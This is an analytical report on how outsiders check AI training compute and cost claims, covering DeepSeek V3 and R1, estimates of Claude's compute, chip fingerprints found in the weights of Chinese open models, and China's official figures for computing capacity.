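| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 30.84 million | 328 |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | about 6 million | about 290 |

The figures for Apertus, an open model, come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments that compares published training runs. The last column uses the same six-operation formula for each model. All three developers used Nvidia chips of the same generation, which ran at speeds within about 20 percent of one another, so DeepSeek's chips did not have to perform unusually well. V3 was cheap to train mainly because it used a tenth as many operations as Llama.

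DeepSeek later published more detailed measurements. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reported that 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.667 million chip-hours, within about 0.1 percent of the figure DeepSeek first reported. The paper also gave a speed of 385 to 432 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 39 to 44 percent of the 16-bit peak. This is higher than the 343 teraFLOP/s from the six-operation formula because it includes the work of comparing each token with others in the same passage, which the formula ignores. With that work included, V3 needs about 250 billion operations per token instead of 222 billion, or 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

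These numbers are consistent with each other, but they all come from DeepSeek. A company that invented its chip-hours could also invent a matching daily rate. The later paper still makes a lie less likely, because each new detail gives engineers elsewhere, many of whom have trained models on the same chips, another chance to find a contradiction.

### What did outside analysts find?

Epoch AI did the calculation soon after R1 came out and found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs. It estimated utilisation at 23 percent of the chips' FP8 peak, assuming DeepSeek used the slower plug-in-card version of the H800. Zhao and colleagues later made clear that the company used the faster version, which lowers the estimate to 17 percent. The correction strengthens Epoch AI's argument that the reported chip-hours were, if anything, high for a model of this kind.

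Mixture-of-experts training is slow because the experts sit on different chips and tokens have to travel between them. Epoch AI estimated that if all the data crossed the slower network between servers, just sending tokens to their experts in the prediction step would take 11 days. The results must also come back, and both transfers are repeated when the software adjusts the weights, so communication alone could easily take longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek reduced this delay by sending each token to at most four servers and by scheduling calculations while data was in transit. Communication delays are therefore a good technical explanation for the run's low share of peak FP8 performance.

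Epoch AI also considered why people doubted the figure. V3's total can look too small because Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute and did much worse on benchmarks. But V3 came later and had a more efficient design, and the same level of ability normally gets cheaper to reach each year.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides a second outside check. It estimates 13.4 trillion training tokens from a rule of thumb of 20 per weight, rather than using DeepSeek's token count. From this it predicts 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, 10 percent below DeepSeek's total. It prices those hours at $2.9 million because it assumes an hourly chip cost a little over half of DeepSeek's. The close match on hours is mild support at best, because developers often depart from the rule of thumb and it is unclear how to apply it to a model that uses only a fraction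 of its weights at a time.

These checks could catch a large lie about chip-hours. Pre-training would have taken 460,000 chip-hours even if the chips had run at their full FP8 speed without pausing, so any lower figure would have been false. If DeepSeek had really used ten times the chip-hours it reported, its chips would have averaged 34 teraFLOP/s, about 3 percent of their 16-bit peak, which is hard to believe of engineers this capable.

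The calculation can't rule out a smaller understatement. If the true figure was 1.5 times as high, as ChinaTalk guessed, the speed would have been 228 teraFLOP/s, or 23 percent of the 16-bit peak. That would be disappointing for a team this good, but other teams have had disappointing runs. The calculation doesn't support the factor of 1.5 either.

The calculation only tests whether DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with one another, so it would also miss false numbers chosen to be consistent. Anyone can count V3's weights in the published files, but the files don't show how many tokens the model was trained on. If DeepSeek had trained on 29.6 trillion tokens in 5.3 million chip-hours and reported half of each number, the calculated speed would still be 343 teraFLOP/s. Nothing suggests that it did this, and 14.8 trillion is close to what Meta reported for Llama.

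### The $1.6 billion estimate

Four days after the crash, Patel and colleagues published an estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H800 and H100. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and of operating them at $944 million. Many readers took these estimates as proof that the $5.576 million figure was false.

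Both figures could be right. V3's 2.788 million chip-hours would occupy a fleet of 50,000 chips for about 56 hours, and the 2,048 chips used to train it would be about 4 percent of that fleet. According to Patel and colleagues, the two companies also used the fleet for trading, research and answering users' questions.

The estimate is also much harder to check than DeepSeek's. Patel and colleagues counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with the rest mostly H20s, a chip that Nvidia weakened further to meet stricter export rules. CSIS describes the sources as anonymous people in the industry, and the detailed model behind the numbers is a paid product. The server cost works out to $32,000 per Hopper chip, which is a believable price, so the $1.6 billion depends almost entirely on the chip count. Patel and colleagues' most confident claim is only that hardware spending was well above $500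 million, which is still around a hundred times the cost of V3's final run.

Patel and colleagues called the "$6M" headline wrong and compared it to passing off one part on a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. This is a fair criticism of the headlines. They also objected that the figure excludes the cost of owning the hardware, which is less convincing because a market rent already includes some of the cost of buying and running the chips. Their better point is that the design was expensive to develop. They reported that a whole team spent several months on multi-head latent attention, which greatly reduces the memory V3 needs when answering.

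DeepSeek's papers allow a rough estimate of the cost of one excluded experiment. Before using FP8 for the full run, the company tested it on two smaller models, training each on about 1 trillion tokens and comparing the results with 16-bit training. The larger was about the size of V2, DeepSeek's previous model, which needs 155 billion operations per token. One FP8 run and one 16-bit run of that size would take about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8 percent of V3's compute. At V3's training speed and $2 per GPU-hour, they would cost around $450,000. A laboratory runs many experiments to develop a model like V3, though most are smaller than this one.

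The full cost depends on how much of the fleet's time went into V3 and the research behind it. If the servers last four years, $1.6 billion comes to $400 million a year. A tenth of one year's use would be $40 million, and half would be $200 million, before salaries and electricity. Total development cost was therefore probably many times $5.576 million, but outsiders don't have the information to say how many.

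### Did DeepSeek hide better chips?

The H100 was never legal to sell to China. As CSIS points out, a company that trained on smuggled H100s would have a strong incentive to write "H800" in its paper. SemiAnalysis's count includes 10,000 H100s, and some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek used H100s to train R1. In June 2025, American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the export controls began. Nvidia, which had its own interest in the matter as a chip seller facing export controls, replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to a Reuters article carried by CTV News.

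The design of V3 is better evidence than either statement. The analyst Ben Thompson observed that many of DeepSeek's innovations are useful mainly when the links between chips are slow. For example, DeepSeek sent each token to at most four servers and set aside 20 processing units on every chip for moving data. Engineers with plenty of H100s would have had much less reason to do this. CSIS accepts that V3 could have been trained entirely on H800s, but adds that this doesn't show what else the company owned.

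If DeepSeek had secretly trained V3 on H100s instead of H800s, the cost figure would change very little, although the discovery would matter a great deal for export-control policy. The two chips have the same peak speed in the number formats used for AI, so the run would have needed about as many chip-hours on H100s, or somewhat fewer because H100s have faster links between chips. The dispute over which chips DeepSeek has, and how many, has continued with its 2026 models.

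In a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2026) quoted a statement from Nvidia's records that V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". The same words appear in the abstract of DeepSeek's own paper, so the Nvidia employee very likely copied them from there, in which case the letter would not independently confirm the figure.

The letter shows that Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek train more efficiently, as Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) also reported. The $5.576 million figure also omits the value of this expert help, which another laboratory trying to repeat the run for that amount might not get.

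### Did DeepSeek learn from OpenAI's models?

OpenAI told the New York Times on 29 January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had "inappropriately distilled" its models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can transfer much of an expensive model's ability at low cost. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers from doing this to build a competing model. Patel and colleagues also suspected that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI.

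CSIS considers the evidence quite strong, mainly because early DeepSeek models often introduced themselves as ChatGPT. But the web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and a model trained on enough of it might make the same mistake without anyone intending it. In an updated version of its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek acknowledges that its web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It denies deliberately adding such material during the "cooldown", the last part of pre-training, but the accusation could apply to any stage.

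If the accusation that DeepSeek trained V3 on outputs from OpenAI's models is true, the number of chip-hours stays the same, because training on a token takes the same amount of computation regardless of its source. But OpenAI would have borne part of the cost of V3's abilities, and a laboratory without access to a stronger model's outputs would have to spend more than DeepSeek did to match them.

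### The later figure for R1

Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek had left R1's compute out of its January 2025 paper on purpose, because the number would have exposed a larger fleet than the company's story suggested. In September 2025 a peer-reviewed version appeared in the journal Nature with a cost of $294,000. DeepSeek again assumed $2 per H800 chip-hour:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
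|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers for later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The training hours are consistent with the number of chips. DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1, which comes to 101,376 and 40,960 chip-hours. Reuters attributed the full $294,000 to the 80-hour R1 run, which accounts for only $82,000 of it.

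The $294,000 figure for R1 is even narrower than V3's, because R1 started as a copy of V3's base model and the figure excludes the cost of training that model. Adding V3's final run brings the total to about $5.9 million. DeepSeek also left out preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which it ran on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The company had not acknowledged owning A100s before, but this wasn't evidence of smuggling, since High-Flyer had bought 10,000 of them in 2021, before the export controls. The table has no entry for the work of checking and rewriting the example answers, or for training the smaller models that DeepSeek built from R1's outputs and released with it.

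R1's reported hours are harder for outsiders to check than V3's. R1 learned mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers to a question and the training software rewards the better ones. The compute depends on how many answers it wrote and how long they were. In early 2025 Epoch AI had to guess the number of answers, and it estimated R1's cost at about $1 million, more than three times what DeepSeek later reported. It estimated that the first phase alone took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. To do that much computation in R1-Zero's reported hours, each chip would have had to run at about 1,670 teraFLOP/s, or 84 percent of its FP8 peak, which no one achieves in practice.

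So either the reported hours are too low or, more likely, Epoch AI's guess was too high. Epoch AI had warned that the guess was the least certain part of its calculation. Epoch AI assumed 65,536 answers in each round of training, whereas DeepSeek's updated paper gives 512 for a similar run on a smaller model. Another Chinese laboratory, MiniMax, reported 258,000 H800 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*. R1's figure is lower, but close enough to be believable.

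### How much of the $5.576 million can outsiders confirm?

The reported hours for each training stage add up to 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 per chip-hour. A model of V3's published size could be trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in that time. If the token count is right, this arithmetic also rules out a tenfold understatement of the hours.

It is plausible that DeepSeek used the GPU hours and tokens it reported, and only H800s. The implied training speed is ordinary, the design suits the chip, and no analyst has found a contradiction in the company's papers. Proof would require logs from the training run or the data centre's records, and DeepSeek has published neither. R1's reported 147,000 GPU hours are also plausible, but there is less evidence for them.

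Outsiders can't know how many chips DeepSeek had, how much chip time it spent on experiments and failed runs, or whether it deliberately used OpenAI's outputs. Total development cost depends on the first two, so V3 may have cost $50 million or several hundred million to develop. There is no sign that DeepSeek's number was false, and its definition didn't change. The figure was narrow and clearly labeled, but most people who repeated it left out the label.

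## Can outsiders tell how much compute a model took and which chips it used?

DeepSeek made V3 unusually easy to check by publishing its size, token count and chip-hours. Most developers publish less. For closed models, whose weights are secret, outsiders may have to guess every number in the calculation, and their estimates of training compute can be several times too high or too low. Open weights allow another kind of check, which a researcher used in November 2026 to identify the type of chip on which four Chinese laboratories had started their newest models.

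### How do outsiders estimate training compute?

The simplest method is to count six operations per weight in use for each training token. This requires the model's size and a token count from the developer. If both numbers are right, the result is close, and for V3 it was about 11 percent too low.

The formula is less accurate when a developer relies heavily on reinforcement learning, because a published token count usually covers only pre-training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that compute for reasoning training grows roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Growth that fast can't last long, but even a short period of it can make the estimate much too low. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, a calculation based on pre-training tokens gives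 only half the total.

An analyst who doesn't know a model's size can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation. Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s trains a model for 90 days. If every chip works on the run in 16-bit arithmetic at 30 to 45 percent of peak speed, the run takes 2.3 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If half the chips are doing other work, the lower figure drops to 1.2 × 10^26. If the developer uses FP8 at the same utilisation, the upper figure rises to 6.9 × 10^26. The lowest and highest estimates differ sixfold, even though the analyst knows the exact size of the fleet and the dates of the run.

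Analysts can easily get the number format wrong when they estimate compute from chip-hours. V3's chips achieved only 17 percent of their FP8 peak, so an analyst who knew V3's pre-training chip-hours and assumed 40 percent would have estimated 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the correct figure.

Some analysts who know neither a model's size nor its hardware estimate its compute by finding a model with similar test scores and known compute. This is the least reliable method. The forum post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares three families of older models on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Gopher, from 2021, reached the same score with roughly a tenth of the compute used by Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, although both are newer, from 2023. Estimating one family's compute from another's results could therefore give an answer about ten times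 too high or too low.

Reinforcement learning has further weakened the link between scores and compute. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127 on it and its reasoning model o1 scores 142.5, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The two models were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, so most of the gain must have come later. Epoch AI thinks o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Anyone who assumed that such a large gain required a much larger training run would have badly overestimated o1's compute.

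### Did analysts overestimate Claude?

Anthropic's Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, and he attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. The company had corrected one such estimate in early 2025, when it told the writer of an article that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train (Willison, 2025). At $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, $30 million pays for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

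Vladimir Nesov's guess about the Claude Opus 4 series shows how reasonable assumptions can produce an error of this size. Nesov set it out in a comment on the post by backslashN. He had assumed 650 billion weights in use per token, partly to fit the profit Anthropic makes on serving customers, and 120 training tokens for each of those weights:

6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

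After Anthropic's statement he lowered both numbers:

6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The size fell because Nesov had assumed that the chips serving customers ran at 60 to 70 percent of their peak performance. He now assumes about 40 percent, which makes each answer more expensive to produce, so a model with the same costs would be smaller. He also now thinks that Anthropic trained in 16-bit arithmetic rather than FP8. None of these changes is extreme, but together they cut the estimate by three-quarters and move the model from well above California's 10^26 threshold to below it. The new figure does not independently support Anthropic, because Nesov chose the assumptions to fit what the company had said.

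Like other laboratories, Anthropic benefits from reporting low figures, especially ones that keep a model under California's threshold. But since June 2026 it has argued for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says this could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A company trying to avoid the law would be unlikely to ask for that, so Anthropic's statement about its training compute is probably true.

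The figures could still leave out some of the compute behind a model. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that they include reinforcement learning. But a developer can also train a model on the outputs of a larger one, and a total for the smaller model would then leave out the larger one's training, much as R1's $294,000 left out the cost of training V3.

Analysts can also guess too low. A developer may keep training an existing model and release the result under a new version number, and an analyst who counts only the latest stage will miss most of the compute. Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic release models this way. Estimates for Claude were mostly too high because Anthropic's methods improved faster than outsiders assumed. The same analysts might underestimate the compute of a developer that uses ordinary methods and a great deal of reinforcement learning.

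### How can weights reveal a chip?

The type of chip is sometimes much easier to establish than the amount of compute. The evidence comes from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which Will DePue published on 12 November 2026. DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the non-profit research group.

Before training a new model, developers normally set its weights to random-looking numbers. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains that PyTorch, a common program for building models, computes these numbers from a single number called the seed, so the same seed and settings always give the same starting weights. To save time, the chip splits the job among hundreds of thousands of parallel threads, each of which produces its own fixed list of numbers. The number of threads determines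 where those numbers go. For example, the first thread's numbers fill positions 1, 4 and 7 if there are three threads, but positions 1, 5 and 9 if there are four.

The arrangement of the weights therefore depends on how many threads the chip ran. For a large model, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores, and Nvidia's generations have different numbers of cores:

| Chips | Generation | Cores | Threads |
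|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 | Hopper | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | Blackwell | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | Blackwell | 152 | 311,296 |

Training overwrites most of this pattern but leaves traces. Weights reserved for words that never appeared in the training text stay almost exactly where they started, and the others still faintly resemble their initial values. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the one that best reproduced the traces in each model. He then tested that combination on weights he had kept out of the search.

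Even a weak correlation can be strong evidence because a model has so many weights. If a candidate pattern has a correlation of r with N weights, it is about r × √N standard deviations, or "sigma", above the average for unrelated numbers. A correlation of just 0.001 across 10 billion weights is 100 sigma. With 6 trillion attempts, some wrong candidates will score well by luck, and Unemployment Labs expected the highest of these scores to be about 8 sigma. Luck is not a serious explanation for the six models that matched Blackwell, because the strongest evidence for each ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma and the weakest single test reached 20.

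A strong match might not mean what DePue thinks it does, so he also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The results agreed with the developers' statements in all 24 cases. A method that misread one model in eight would get all 24 right only about 4 percent of the time. In one especially relevant case, Nvidia says it used the GB200 for one phase of training its Nemotron-3 Ultra, and that model shows the 152-core layout.

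### Which models matched Blackwell?

The United States requires a licence to export Blackwell chips to China, and Unemployment Labs found no report of such a licence. Six models from four Chinese developers nevertheless matched Blackwell chips. The table also gives DePue's estimates of how many chips each final training run needed.

| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | Matching chips | Estimated number | Range |
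|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June | B200 or B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |
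| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | November | GB200 or GB300 | – | – |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further training, so the six models may come from only five separate starts. DePue reproduced the patterns of V4-Flash and K3 on physical Blackwell chips.

Earlier models from all four developers matched Hopper. Moonshot's switch from Hopper to Blackwell is visible in Kimi K2.7-Code, which the company posted six weeks before K3. Most of that model's weights date from the Hopper era, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. DeepSeek evidently had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell system, since the two V4 models have different layouts.

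The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all still matched Hopper. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in the model's weights.

One other chip, AMD's MI300X, could have produced the Blackwell patterns. The United States also restricts this chip, and it has the same layouts if its operator configures it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. But AMD and Nvidia chips give slightly different results in one of the calculations. In V4-Flash, DePue found 377 values where the two should differ, and the published weights agreed with Nvidia in 363 of them and with AMD in none. The test was inconclusive in the other five cases, but AMD is an unlikely explanation for them too, because a laboratory would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way for no obvious benefit.

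Estimates of the number of chips are far less certain than estimates of the type. DePue multiplied each model's size by the amount of its training data, then assumed 35 percent utilisation and, for most models, a run of two to three months. The same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. But V3 is a favourable case because DeepSeek also published its token count. For V4-Flash, the top of the range is 18 times the bottom.

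DePue priced the chips at about $70,000 each, so the five clusters together would cost more than half a billion dollars. He also suggests that the laboratories' total spending on export-controlled chips is probably in the billions. The weights provide no evidence for that total. A laboratory that rented its chips would also have paid much less than the purchase price.

### Did the Blackwell chips do the training?

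The pattern shows which chip produced the starting weights, but a laboratory could create those weights on one machine and train the model on others, or use a mixture of chips. DePue says that the match supports Blackwell training without proving it. Owen points out that TechCrunch went further and said the laboratories had trained the models on the restricted chips.

The 24 test cases make TechCrunch's reading more likely. In every case, DePue's method detected that the developer had started the model on the same kind of chip it disclosed using for training. Developers therefore seem to routinely use the same kind of chip for both. It would also be strange to obtain scarce Blackwell chips and use them only for a job that takes a tiny fraction of the run. But the test cases can't show how much of the training ran on Blackwell chips, because a laboratory could add other chips later.

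Huawei's chips are the most obvious candidates for some of the work. DeepSeek V4 runs on them, which many people took as a sign that China was becoming less dependent on Nvidia. AI Proem's *Part 2* rightly warned that this doesn't prove Huawei can replace Nvidia for frontier training, since running a finished model is a different task. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has discussed the company's Huawei hardware with investors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* equates 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips with 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwells. On that basis, V4-Pro would have needed roughly 6,000 to 8,000 910Cs. But the 910C doesn't support FP8, the format DeepSeek uses for training, so switching to it would have been awkward.

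Ant Group's case is similar. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes the company's Ling models as using training optimised for domestic chips, with performance close to the H800's. However, Ling-3.0-flash matches Nvidia's Hopper chips, and Ling-3.1-flash matches its Blackwell chips. Ant could have used domestic chips for earlier models or for part of the work on these two, but it evidently had Nvidia chips as well.

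### Where were the chips?

DePue's study doesn't show where the chips were or whether a laboratory bought, rented or smuggled them, so it can't show that anyone broke the law. American rules at the time mainly restricted where a chip could go. A Chinese company could use Nvidia chips in Malaysia remotely without breaking those rules, according to an investor quoted in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

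Officials and journalists had already made more specific accusations. In December 2025 The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that suppliers had installed Blackwell chips in data centres abroad, let inspectors approve them, then dismantled them and shipped them to China for DeepSeek (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says*, 2025). DeepSeek did not respond, and Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and that the story "seems far-fetched". In 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips believed to be in Inner Mongolia (The Decoder, *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*).

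In July 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot, writing that it had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Buying the chips was illegal but renting them apparently wasn't, according to the same article. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account, Stan (2026) reported in *White House*.

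DePue's results fit the officials' claims about the type of chip. K3's layout matches a GB200 or GB300, and both V4 models match Blackwell. This is valuable evidence because the officials had published no technical evidence and their government had an interest in the accusation. But K3's weights would look the same whether Moonshot used its own servers in China or rented servers in Thailand, and that difference is what matters legally.

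The companies' statements about their older models are consistent with the study's findings. DeepSeek said it used H800s for V3, and Moonshot said the same of Kimi K2 and K2.5. All three models match Hopper, the H800's architecture. Since the H800, H100 SXM and H200 share a layout, the study can't rule out that DeepSeek trained V3 on smuggled H100s.

### Could a laboratory hide the evidence?

A developer can prevent this analysis by keeping its model's weights secret. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can search Claude's weights for a thread layout. Outsiders can therefore use the method mainly to scrutinize laboratories that publish their weights, which include many of China's best.

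A laboratory can also disguise its weights before publishing them. The official who spoke to Reuters expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips before releasing its model. If the company tried, it missed this one. Now that DePue has explained the method, a developer could defeat it by creating the starting weights on an older chip and moving them to Blackwell for training. A Blackwell match in a future model would still be strong evidence, but a Hopper match would be much weaker evidence than it was before November 2026.

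## What does China's official AI computing figure count?

Weights can identify the type of chip used for a single model, but an agreement that assigned duties by national capacity would need national totals. China publishes one every quarter. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's intelligent computing capacity at 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year.

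The National Data Administration, a separate government body, publishes its own totals in petaFLOPS, which are thousandths of an EFLOPS. The table converts them.

| Date | Ministry, EFLOPS | Data bodies, EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | – |
| March 2025 | 748 | – |
| June 2025 | 788 | – |
| August 2025 | – | 780 |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | – |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1,590 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | – |
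| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2,400 |
| July 2026 | – | 2,450 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | – |

The September 2025 entry is derived from the 146 percent growth rate. The 2,400 figure comes from the director of the National Institute of Data Development, another state body (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

The two series nearly matched in 2025. The administration's figure of 780 EFLOPS, reported in *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (Xinhua, 2025), was close to the ministry's June figure. *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (Xinhua, 2026) and *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026) gave the same year-end figure, each from a different body. By June 2026, the data institute's figure was 10 percent above the ministry's. *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026) gives the administration's July figure, which is 12 percent above the ministry's June figure but only 2 percent above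 the data institute's.

### Why did the total rise eightfold in three months?

The ministry's figure rose from 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 to 748 in March 2025, then by only 5 percent in the following quarter. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) attributed the increase to the expansion of data centres, but also reported that the number of equipment racks in use had grown by only 18.5 percent.

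China could hardly have installed enough chips in one quarter to supply the extra 658 EFLOPS, which equals about 665,000 H100s in dense FP16. Chinese customers bought just over 2.7 million AI chips of all kinds in 2024, or about 675,000 a quarter, according to market data in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry. Nearly every chip bought in an average quarter would have had to match the H100, which Nvidia couldn't legally sell to China. The H20, which it could sell there, runs at 148 teraFLOP/s in FP16, so the increase would have required more than 4 million of them.

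Most of this capacity probably existed already. People's Posts and Telecommunications News reported that the market research company IDC forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for China in 2025, an increase of over 40 percent. IDC's figure for 2024 must therefore have been no more than about 740 EFLOPS. That is roughly eight times what the ministry reported for the end of that year, and almost exactly what it reported three months later. The ministry seems to have adopted a measure similar to IDC's.

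A change in number format would explain much of the difference. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) converted the speeds of AI chips to FP32, which uses 32 bits per number. CAICT's 2025 report labels the ministry's 788 EFLOPS as FP16. According to 高, the National Data Administration's figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 is also labeled FP16. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) gives the 90 EFLOPS figure without a format.

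How much a switch from FP32 to FP16 raises a total depends on the chips. An H100 is rated at 67 teraFLOP/s in FP32 and 989 in dense FP16, a fifteenfold difference. For Nvidia's older V100, the difference is eightfold. Applying the rule of thumb that halving the bits doubles the speed would give a factor of two. An eightfold jump is well within this range, but the range is so wide that the size of the jump can't confirm that a switch in precision caused it.

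The ministry may also have started counting more chips. CAICT's 2021 white paper put AI computing at over 40 percent of a national total of 135 EFLOPS in 2020, or at least 54 EFLOPS in FP32. If the ministry's 90 EFLOPS covered the same kinds of machines in the same format, China's AI capacity grew by at most two-thirds in four years. That is very hard to believe, since those years included the boom after ChatGPT. The ministry's figure probably left out many chips that CAICT had counted, in which case some of the later jump came from including them.

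The ministry appears not to have published an explanation. Its new five-year plan, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), uses 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025 as the baseline for its 2030 target and doesn't mention the earlier series. A changed definition is still more likely than an invented number, because IDC had separately arrived at a similar total. Comparing the ministry's figures for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 gives a misleading growth rate, an almost eighteenfold increase in Chinese AI capacity in one year.

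Growth since March 2025 is easier to defend because the figures for June (788 EFLOPS) and the end of the year (1,590 EFLOPS) are both labeled FP16, so a change of number format probably doesn't explain the increase between them. The 51 percent rise in the last three months of 2025 still looks odd, since capacity has grown by 16 to 19 percent in each quarter of 2026 so far. But the number of racks in use also rose, from 10.85 million in June 2025 (Gu, 2025, *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*) to 13.73 million at the end of the year, so at least some of the growth probably came from added hardware.

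### What was the 748 EFLOPS 35 percent of?

People's Posts and Telecommunications News also said that the 748 EFLOPS made up 35 percent of China's total computing power. At that share, the total would have been about 2,140 EFLOPS, but China Daily had reported 280 EFLOPS for the end of 2024.

A change in how the ministry rated AI chips can't account for this. Ordinary servers and supercomputers totaled 190 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. For the 35 percent figure to be right, they would have had to reach about 1,390 EFLOPS by March, a sevenfold increase. Ordinary processors speed up far less than AI chips when they calculate with shorter numbers. AI would have made up 80 percent of the total if ordinary processors had not been re-rated, and 66 percent even if re-rating had doubled their 190 EFLOPS.

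The same article gives some support for the second of these shares. It cites the National Data Administration as reporting that AI accounted for 80.8 percent of computing power that quarter in the eight regional hubs where China concentrates its data centres.

The 35 percent may come from an old target. The government's 2023 action plan, in a translation by CSET at Georgetown University, set the same share for AI by 2025. The writer may have combined the new capacity figure with that planned share. This is a guess, but no reading of the two published totals gives 35 percent.

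### How does the government count the chips?

CAICT's 2021 white paper is the fullest public description of a method. It estimates the stock of AI chips from sales:

AI capacity = sum over the last six years of (chips shipped that year × average speed of that year's chips)

The shipment data come from the research companies IDC and Gartner. For supercomputers, CAICT used the Top500 list and information from manufacturers. It left out personal computers, phones and small "edge" devices, and the American translators note that it also left out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

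The six-year limit is CAICT's assumption about how long a server lasts. A chip sold in 2020 would count at full speed through 2025 and drop out of the total in 2026, whether it had broken down in its first year or was still running.

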